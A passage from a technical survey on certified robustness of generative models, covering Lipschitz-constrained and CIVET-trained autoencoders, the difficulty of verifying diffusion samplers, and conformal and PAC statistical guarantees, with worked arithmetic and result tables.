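This product can be much higher than the true constant. If one matrix doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next does the reverse, each has a constant of 2 and the product is 4. But applied together they leave every vector unchanged, so the true constant is 1. With ten such pairs, the product exceeds a million and the true constant is still 1. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking* that the product is typically too pessimistic for a network trained in the ordinary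 way, so training has to control the constants.

Barrett and colleagues did this by making each weight matrix orthonormal, so that it acts much like a rotation and has a constant of 1. During training, they repeatedly replace W with

W(I + ½(I − WᵀW))

A direction that W stretches by a factor s is then stretched by 1.5s − 0.5s³. Repeating this step from s = 0.5 gives 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999. To give a network of L layers a Lipschitz constant of at most M, each layer's output is multiplied by M^(1/L). For M = 5 and three layers, this multiplier is 1.71.

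Their hidden layers use GroupSort, which sorts small groups of values, instead of ReLU. A ReLU is flat over half its input range, which leaves unused some of the change that the constraint permits. GroupSort is piecewise linear, so the only activations in their networks that aren't are the sigmoids at the outputs of the decoder and of the encoder's standard deviation.

Attention does not fit this scheme because it multiplies values computed from its input, and the slope of a product xy with respect to x is y, which has no upper limit. Brau and colleagues identify attention as the exception among standard layers. Layer normalisation has a finite Lipschitz constant, but it can be very high.

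### A guarantee for every image

Let a be the Lipschitz constant of the decoder and b that of the encoder's mean. For their strongest result, Barrett and colleagues fix σ at the same value for every image. Take an image and an altered copy at a Euclidean distance h, and draw a latent vector for each. The means differ by at most b·h, and the independent noise adds 2‖σ‖² to the average squared distance between the latent vectors. The two reconstructions can be more than r apart only if the latent vectors are more than r/a apart. By Markov's inequality, the probability of this is at most the average squared distance divided by (r/a)²:

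P(reconstructions more than r apart) ≤ a²(b²h² + 2‖σ‖²)/r²

The published bound has 4‖σ‖² because one step of its proof is looser. Barrett and colleagues also derive a bound that is tighter in some cases.

The result depends only on numbers that the user chooses before training and holds for every possible image, but it is weak. The experiments used r = 8 and a required probability of one half. With a = b = 5 and ‖σ‖ = 0.1, the published bound guarantees that probability for changes up to h = 0.22, which is about two grey levels per pixel when spread evenly over a 784-pixel digit. With a = b = 10, h falls to 0.05.

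An r of 8 is also a loose limit. It corresponds to a squared distance of 64, and Dathathri and colleagues' smaller threshold of about 41 already allowed one digit to turn into another. The limit only has to hold slightly more than half the time.

Barrett and colleagues tested three-layer networks with 512 neurons in each hidden layer and 10 latent variables on handwritten digits and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. They trained every network on a 2017 laptop. Attacks failed well beyond the certified distances, so the bounds were often loose. At every constant they tried, the constrained models withstood larger changes on average than an ordinary autoencoder. The useful constants were between about 5 and 10. Lower values damaged the reconstructions too much, and higher values left the models about as fragile as ordinary autoencoders.

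The constraint also makes the model a worse generator unless training compensates. A decoder with a Lipschitz constant of 5 can reproduce two images that are 8 apart only if their latent vectors are at least 1.6 apart. The encodings therefore spread far beyond the standard normal distribution from which a user would draw new latent vectors. Giving more weight to the penalty on μ and σ reduced this problem.

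In one respect, the Lipschitz approach provides more information about the generator than the other methods in this section, because its bound holds everywhere in latent space and doesn't require running a verifier. If the decoder's constant is 5, any two latent vectors 0.1 apart produce images at most 0.5 apart.

### Reducing random latent vectors to a box

*Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* (Xu, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) removed both the Lipschitz constraint and the fixed σ. Its method, CIVET, certifies an upper bound on an autoencoder's reconstruction error. For every image within ε of the original, the error stays below this bound with a chosen probability q, usually 95%.

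Computing this error exactly is impractical. There are infinitely many altered images, the encoder maps each one to its own Gaussian distribution of latent vectors, and the decoder turns each Gaussian into a distribution with no convenient formula.

CIVET avoids the problem by using a support set, a set S of latent vectors that has probability at least q under each of those Gaussians. Let t be the decoder's largest error on S. Whichever altered image the encoder receives, the latent vector falls in S with probability at least q, so the error is at most t with at least that probability.

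The remaining problem involves a deterministic decoder on a fixed latent region, which any of the earlier verifiers could attempt. Dvijotham and colleagues' 2018 bound also counted every draw outside a box as a violation, but its latent distribution was fixed, whereas CIVET needs one set that works for a whole family of distributions.

Any S that meets the condition gives a sound bound, but using the entire latent space would make the bound useless. Xu and colleagues use boxes because interval arithmetic can propagate them directly through the decoder.

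### Computing the support set

Interval arithmetic on the encoder first gives the ranges of μ and σ for each latent variable. Let μ lie between m₁ and m₂, and let s be the largest possible σ. CIVET looks for an interval of the form

[m₁ − ζ, m₂ + ζ]

and makes ζ as small as it can. The interval captures the least probability when σ = s and μ is at one end of its range. A larger σ always moves probability out of an interval that contains the mean. Moving the mean away from the middle loses more probability on the nearer side than it gains on the other. So CIVET needs to check only one distribution:

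Φ(ζ/s) − Φ(−(m₂ − m₁ + ζ)/s) ≥ q

The left side increases with ζ, so a binary search finds the smallest value that works. If the search stops early, CIVET uses the upper end of the remaining range, which is slightly too large but still sound.

In Xu and colleagues' example, μ lies between 0 and 1, σ lies between 1 and 2, and q is 95%. The search gives ζ = 3.54 and the interval from −3.54 to 4.54. For μ = 1 and σ = 2, the upper end is 1.77 standard deviations above the mean and the lower end is 2.27 below it, so the probability inside the interval is 0.9616 − 0.0116 = 0.95. Extending the range of μ by the usual 1.96 standard deviations at each end would give −3.92 to 4.92, which is about 9% wider.

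For any one image, the d latent variables are independent, so their probabilities multiply and each interval has to capture a probability of q^(1/d). For 32 variables and q = 95%, this is 99.84%, so the box extends about 3.2 standard deviations on either side of the mean even if the mean hardly varies. In their decoder proofs, Dathathri and colleagues considered at most half a standard deviation. CIVET can use the larger box because it trains the decoder to perform well there.

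### How the bound enters the loss

The ends of the box depend on the encoder's weights, and the error bound over the box depends on the decoder's weights, so gradient descent can train both networks to reduce the bound. Training can do this by making the encoder's μ less sensitive to the pixels, making its σ smaller, or making the decoder's output vary less within the box.

A single large box makes the training too cautious, because interval bounds loosen quickly as the box grows. Widening an interval from three to four standard deviations each side makes it a third longer but adds only about 0.26 percentage points of probability. CIVET therefore uses three boxes, with probabilities of 65%, 80% and 95%. If E₆₅, E₈₀ and E₉₅ are the bounds on the decoder's loss over them, the certified part of the training loss is

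0.65·E₆₅ + 0.15·E₈₀ + 0.15·E₉₅

Each weight after the first is the extra probability that the larger box captures. CIVET trains on the ordinary loss alone for the first 250 batches. Over the next 250, it adds the certified loss and raises ε from zero to its full value. The rest of training uses both losses at the full ε.

Interval arithmetic is a crude way to verify a finished network, but it is fast, and the training can adapt the weights to it.

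### Results on images

Xu and colleagues compared CIVET with ordinary and adversarial training. The encoder and decoder each had three convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, and the autoencoders used 32 latent variables for digits and 64 for CIFAR-10. The table gives the mean squared error per pixel. The attack column shows the worse result of two attacks, and the certified error holds with 95% probability.

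| Images and ε | Training | No change | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.1 | Ordinary | 0.0023 | 0.0873 | 0.1426 |
| | Adversarial | 0.0025 | 0.0102 | 0.0648 |
| | CIVET | 0.0027 | 0.0078 | 0.0089 |
| Digits, 0.3 | Ordinary | 0.0023 | 0.0922 | 0.1884 |
| | Adversarial | 0.0027 | 0.0386 | 0.0972 |
| | CIVET | 0.0031 | 0.0261 | 0.0274 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Ordinary | 0.0041 | 0.0216 | 0.0340 |
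| | Adversarial | 0.0041 | 0.0068 | 0.0167 |
| | CIVET | 0.0049 | 0.0054 | 0.0055 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary | 0.0041 | 0.0801 | 0.2098 |
| | Adversarial | 0.0043 | 0.0173 | 0.0760 |
| | CIVET | 0.0062 | 0.0124 | 0.0153 |

The certified column alone overstates CIVET's advantage, because the certificates rely on interval arithmetic, which suits CIVET's networks but gives loose bounds on the others. A tighter verifier would probably certify lower errors for the adversarially trained models.

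But looseness can't explain the whole difference. In all four settings, CIVET's certified error is lower than the error the stronger attack caused in the adversarially trained model. CIVET's certificates are also close to the attack results, so a better verifier could improve them only a little.

Dathathri and colleagues' error threshold of 41 corresponds to 0.052 per pixel. CIVET's certified error on digits is about half that at ε = 0.3, a perturbation large enough to turn a black pixel dark grey.

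### Wireless channels

The other test used FIRE, an autoencoder that predicts the radio channel from a mobile-phone base station to a device, using the station's measurements of the channel in the opposite direction. Its encoder and decoder each have seven fully connected layers, and it has 50 latent variables. The data were 10,000 measurements from a 10-by-7-metre room.

The table gives the prediction's signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, first without perturbation and then the certified value. Higher is better. The perturbation size is a percentage of the channel's average amplitude.

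| Perturbation | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | CIVET |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 17.8, 4.1 | 17.8, 6.9 | 16.6, 15.0 |
| 20% | 17.8, 1.3 | 17.4, 4.7 | 16.3, 14.6 |
| 25% | 17.8, −2.4 | 17.4, 3.2 | 15.8, 13.9 |

A negative ratio means that the error could be stronger than the signal. At 25%, CIVET instead guarantees an error of at most about 4% of the signal's power. The ordinary model's error is 1.7% when nothing disturbs it.

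The attack results on FIRE are less reliable. The attack reduced the ordinary model to 5.4 dB with a 15% perturbation but only to 10.2 dB with 25%. Every perturbation allowed at 15% is also allowed at 25%, so the attack at 25% must have missed much more damaging perturbations.

### CIVET against the Lipschitz method

Xu and colleagues also trained Lipschitz-constrained autoencoders. Both methods used Barrett and colleagues' small fully connected design for digits and their convolutional design for CIFAR-10. The table gives the error on unchanged images, then the certified error.

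| Images and ε | Lipschitz | CIVET |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.1 | 0.0049, 0.0253 | 0.0038, 0.0230 |
| Digits, 0.3 | 0.0064, 0.0486 | 0.0043, 0.0507 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.0083, 0.0105 | 0.0049, 0.0055 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.0112, 0.0267 | 0.0062, 0.0153 |

On digits, the certified errors are nearly equal, and CIVET's main benefit is better ordinary reconstruction. On CIFAR-10, CIVET is clearly better on both measures. The test favours CIVET, because the Lipschitz method limits the Euclidean length of a change rather than the change to each pixel. Changing every pixel of a digit by 0.1 gives a length of 2.8, more than ten times the distance of 0.22 in the earlier example.

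On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, training with CIVET took 296 minutes on one graphics processor, compared with 45 for ordinary training, 68 for adversarial training and 73 for the Lipschitz method. Using only the 95% box cut the time to 86 minutes but raised the ordinary error from 0.0062 to 0.0075 and the certified error from 0.0153 to 0.0219.

### The price, and the models it leaves out

CIVET raised the ordinary reconstruction error by 17% to 51% in the image tests, with the largest increase on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. A decoder that must return nearly the same picture throughout a large box cannot use small latent differences to draw fine detail. Xu and colleagues reduced the added error by finding a harmful altered image and training on a box around it with a tenth of the original radius. This box leaves out most of the permitted changes, so the training bound is no longer sound, but the final certificate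 still covers the full range. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the ordinary error fell from 0.0062 to 0.0054, and the certified error stayed almost the same.

These models are tiny by current standards. The layer sizes imply that CIVET's CIFAR-10 decoder has only about a million weights, while the autoencoder in Ovis-Image has 80 million parameters. Lipschitz training, at least, works on much larger classifiers. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) trained Lipschitz-constrained classifiers with one to two billion parameters on ImageNet, a large set of photographs. It replaced attention, whose Lipschitz constant is hard to control, with simple shifts of features between neighbouring positions. A classifier can discard the fine detail that a decoder has to produce, so this result may not carry over to generators.

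CIVET's guarantee also covers only reconstructions of images near a given one, not new images that the decoder generates from latent vectors drawn from the standard normal distribution. Xu and colleagues report reconstruction errors, but not the quality of newly generated images.

Certified training changes a model's weights, so it cannot certify an existing generator. Verifying an existing decoder still requires methods such as duality and semidefinite programming, and CIVET's interval arithmetic is a poor substitute for them. For the ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 autoencoder at a perturbation size of 8/255, it could certify only that the error was at most 0.21, about 50 times the model's error on unaltered images.

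## Statistical guarantees for diffusion models

The generators in the earlier proofs turn a latent vector into data in a single pass. Diffusion models and the related flow-matching models, which are newer and simpler, run one large network many times. This repetition makes both very hard to bound, and the guarantees available for large models of this kind are statistical.

### One network, many steps

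Kunkel (2025), in *Distribution estimation via Flow Matching with Lipschitz guarantees*, describes flow matching as a differential equation:

dx/dt = v(x, t)

At t = 0, x is random noise, and at t = 1 it is a generated image. The network v gives the direction and speed at which x moves in between. A program can't solve the equation exactly, so it takes N small steps of length h = 1/N:

x → x + h·v(x, t)

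A diffusion model's network learns to estimate the noise in a noisy image, and each sampling step removes a little of it. Some samplers also add fresh noise at every step, while others are deterministic and work much like the formula above. *Convergence of Deterministic and Stochastic Diffusion-Model Samplers* (2025) analyses a deterministic sampler that runs the network twice per step, once to take a trial step and once to correct it.

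The starting noise has as many dimensions as the output, so verification also can't rely on the small latent space that made many earlier proofs practical. Stable Diffusion 1 has 16,384 latent numbers, so a sampler that adds fresh noise at each of fifty steps uses more than 800,000 random numbers.

### How the bounds grow

Suppose x is a single number, v = −10x, and the sampler takes fifty steps, so h = 0.02. Each step replaces x with x − 0.2x = 0.8x, so after fifty steps any starting interval shrinks to about 0.000014 of its original width. Interval arithmetic treats x and 0.2x as unrelated, so if x lies between −w and w, it gives a range of −1.2w to 1.2w for the next value. After fifty steps, the computed interval is 1.2⁵⁰ ≈ 9,100 times as wide as at the start. Smaller steps make this worse, because the factor for N steps is (1 + 10/N)ᴺ, which rises towards e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000 as N grows.

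Linear bounds would get this example exactly right, since they can subtract 0.2x from x. With a real network they leave a gap at every step, and later steps can magnify it. Kunkel gives an example in which the magnification is real. The fields v = λx and v = λx + ε differ by only ε, but after one unit of time their solutions differ by

(ε/λ)(e^λ − 1)

With λ = 10 and ε = 0.001, this is about 2.2. Kunkel considers the error of a learned field, but a relaxation gap of the same size can have the same effect. A generator can hardly avoid such expansion everywhere, because it has to map some neighbouring noise vectors to different images.

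### Looking for a deterministic proof

Non-exhaustive searches of arXiv turned up no sound verification of a complete diffusion or flow-matching sampler, so there is no model size to report. None of the scored benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues list for the 2026 verification competition contains such a sampler either.

The closest deterministic work is on neural ordinary differential equations (neural ODEs), which also use a network as the right-hand side of a differential equation. Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues built a tool that bounds their solutions (*Reachability Analysis of a General Class of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, 2022). According to *Efficient Certified Training and Robustness Verification of Neural ODEs* (Zeqiri, Müller and colleagues, 2023), the tool's nonlinear examples had fewer than ten dimensions, and its analysis ignored the numerical solver that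 computes the solution in steps.

Zeqiri and colleagues included the solver in their analysis. Many solvers choose each step's length from an error estimate, so a set of inputs leads to a continuous range of possible step lengths. Their method allows the solver only to keep, double or halve the current length, and merges all paths that reach the same time with the same step length. The number of steps to bound then grows roughly quadratically with the integration time instead of exponentially.

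They tested the method on digit classifiers whose differential equation used two small convolutional layers, with about 19,000 parameters. For pixel changes of up to 0.1, they could not certify any test images on networks with ordinary or adversarial training. The adversarially trained networks nevertheless withstood an attack on 95.4% of the images. Certified training raised the certified share to 89.0% but lowered ordinary accuracy from 98.8% to 95.5%. In a second task, predicting patients' measurements, training needed an extra safeguard against an "exponential accumulation of approximation errors".

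The transformer in Ovis-Image has nearly 400,000 times as many parameters as that differential equation. A sampler with fixed steps avoids the problem of varying step lengths, but errors still accumulate. Bournez and colleagues show that their worst-case hardness results for repeated networks carry over to neural ODEs solved in discrete steps, in as few as five dimensions. Their construction relies on steps that can move two points further apart, and they suspect the hardest cases disappear if no step can do this.

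In robotics, diffusion models propose paths for a robot to follow. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (Nath, Yin and Chou, 2025) calls direct verification of these planners intractable. For a neural ODE planner with three hidden layers of 256 neurons, the computed bounds grew uncontrollably while the real paths stayed within a small area.

They therefore train and verify a small controller instead, typically with two hidden layers of eight neurons, that takes a path as input and can follow different paths without retraining. For each proof, they draw one path from the planner and hold it fixed. A CROWN-based tool then bounds the robot's motion over 100 time steps, for every starting state in a small box and every permitted disturbance. For a simulated quadcopter with 12 state variables, this took 36 minutes. The robot stores several proven paths and,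 when the planner proposes a new one, follows the most similar stored path. The proof is deterministic, but it covers only the controller and the stored paths, so it holds regardless of what the diffusion model proposes.

### What a statistical guarantee promises

A statistical guarantee is derived from random samples, with the network treated as a black box. To set an upper limit on an error that varies from input to input, one draws m inputs independently from some distribution, measures the error on each, and uses the largest error.

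Conformal prediction gives the simplest guarantee about that limit. The error on a new input from the same distribution is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all m + 1 errors, so it exceeds the limit with probability at most 1/(m + 1), which is 0.1% for m = 999. But this probability is an average over all the calibration sets one might have drawn, and it may be higher for a particular set. If the errors vary continuously, the chance that more than 0.1% of inputs exceed the limit is 0.999⁹⁹⁹, or about 37%.

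A PAC guarantee ("probably approximately correct") controls this chance as well. It has two parameters, a risk level α and a failure probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration set, at most a share α of new inputs exceeds the limit. For the largest of m errors, the requirement is

(1 − α)ᵐ ≤ δ

because the limit is too low only if all m inputs missed the worst share α of the distribution. For α = δ = 0.1%, m must be at least 6,905.

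By contrast, a proof over a latent region holds for every point in the region and doesn't depend on a distribution. ApproxLine also reports percentages, but its bounds on them are certain, whereas a PAC bound can be wrong because of an unlucky sample.

### Scoring states with a diffusion model

*Data-Driven Reachability Analysis via Diffusion Models with PAC Guarantees* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses a diffusion network to estimate the reachable set of a physical system from simulated trajectories. The network learns what the system's states typically look like at each time step k. The method uses it only to score how unusual a given state x is, never to generate states.

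To compute the score, the program adds a small amount of known noise ε to x, has the network estimate the noise, and takes the squared error. It averages 24 such errors, eight at each of the three lowest noise levels. The error is small for a typical state, because the network can separate the state from the noise, and larger for an unusual one, because the network counts part of the state as noise.

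The predicted reachable set at step k consists of all states that score at most q_k. To choose q_k, Huang and colleagues score calibration states that the network did not see in training and try 2,000 candidate thresholds. For each threshold, they count the misses, which are the calibration states that score above it, and compute a p-value, an upper bound on the probability of so few misses if the true miss rate were above α. They pick the lowest threshold with a p-value of at most δ/K, where K is the number of time steps. Dividing δ by K makes the guarantee hold at all steps simultaneously.

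They set α to 0.1% and δ to 0.2. So with at least 80% probability over the calibration data, the system lands outside the predicted set at most 0.1% of the time, at every step. The table shows the results. "Overlap" is the area common to the predicted and reference sets, divided by the total area the two sets cover.

| System | State dimensions | Trajectories | Time steps | Overlap | Observed miss rate |
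|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced oscillator | 2 | 1,000,000 | 300 | 0.887 | 0.08% |
| Quadrotor | 6 (2 for the overlap) | 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.827 | 0.091% |
| Chemical reaction on a grid | 8,192 | 10,000 | 50 | Not computable | 0.008% |

On the oscillator, the same calibration reached an overlap of 0.689 with a normalizing flow in place of the diffusion network, and an earlier polynomial method reached 0.381. The diffusion score followed thin, separate parts of the reachable set that the other two filled in.

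The guarantee is about the oscillator, the quadrotor and the reaction, and it holds even if the diffusion network is poor. When Huang and colleagues retrained the oscillator's network on as few as 10 trajectories, the overlap fell to 0.070 but the miss rate stayed at 0.08%, because the calibration compensates for a poor score by accepting far more states. The experiments therefore provide no evidence about whether a diffusion model's own outputs meet any requirement.

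The result for the chemical reaction also has a gap, because the theorem doesn't seem to cover it. A fifth of the 10,000 trajectories went to calibration, leaving 2,000 calibration states per time step. Even if none of them scores above the threshold, the p-value is 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.135, while the theorem requires at most 0.2/50 = 0.004. Reaching that would take 5,519 calibration trajectories. Pooling states from different time steps would give a larger sample, but states from one trajectory are not independent. The set may well be good anyway, since the observed miss rate was below 0.1% in 491 of 500 random splits.

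### The probabilistic mode of NNV3

*NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) presents a new version of a verification tool that normally computes sound output sets. The new version adds a probabilistic mode for networks on which this is intractable. In this mode, the tool samples inputs from the region in question and trains a simpler surrogate model to imitate the network. It then measures the surrogate's errors on a separate calibration set and widens the surrogate's output set by a margin based on those errors. If the widened set avoids all forbidden outputs, the tool reports that the property holds.

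Tumlin and colleagues ask for 99.9% coverage with 99.9% confidence and use 9,230 calibration inputs. This is more than the 6,905 above, and it matches a margin set by the second-largest error. Such a margin is too small only if at most one calibration input fell in the worst 0.1%, which has probability

0.999⁹²³⁰ + 9,230 × 0.001 × 0.999⁹²²⁹ ≈ 0.000999

just under the permitted 0.001. The extra samples keep a single extreme error from setting the margin.

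The test covered three properties of TinyYOLO, an object detector, with pixel changes of up to 1/255. The tool reported that all three hold, taking about two minutes for each. Tumlin and colleagues state that the widened set is not an over-approximation and may omit some outputs.

The approach's running time depends mainly on how long the network takes to run, so in principle it extends to a diffusion sampler. At one second per image, generating 9,230 calibration images would take about two and a half hours. The surrogate may be unnecessary if a program can check each image for the property. In that case, 6,905 independent images without a violation show, with 99.9% confidence, that the sampler violates the property at most 0.1% of the time. The sampler also draws its own noise, so the noise distribution is known exactly, which removes a common weakness of such guarantees. However, Tumlin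 and colleagues did not test a diffusion model, and NNV3 does not yet support attention.

### Rare, adversarial and shifted inputs

A risk level of 0.1% still permits up to 1,000 failures in a million images, and the guarantee doesn't limit how bad they are. Nath and colleagues simulated one of their controllers a million times and found seven collisions. That rate is about 140 times lower than 0.1%, so this controller would easily pass a test at that level. Showing a failure rate below one in a million, again with 99.9% confidence, takes about 6.9 million samples without a single failure. (Nath and colleagues add that their bounds revealed the danger at once, because the computed set touched the obstacle. An overlap of that kind can also be spurious.)

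The guarantee offers little protection against someone who looks for failures. Julian and colleagues' controller withstood thousands of random pixel changes but failed on changes found with a verifier. If a sampler fails on 0.1% of noise vectors, a user who tries 1,000 random vectors has a 63% chance of finding a failure, and one who can search with gradients may need far fewer.

Finally, the calibration inputs must come from the same distribution as the later ones. Nath and colleagues point out that data from a system with feedback often break this condition, and that adaptive versions of conformal prediction guarantee only average coverage over the long run. When Huang and colleagues changed the parameters of their chemical reaction so that it formed stripes instead of spots, their score reliably rejected the new states. They present this as a success because the score identifies states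 that don't belong to the original system. But if a real reaction drifted to those parameters, the predicted set would miss nearly all of the reaction's states. An image generator's noise distribution stays the same, but users' prompts change, and a guarantee calibrated on one collection of prompts does not extend to the next.
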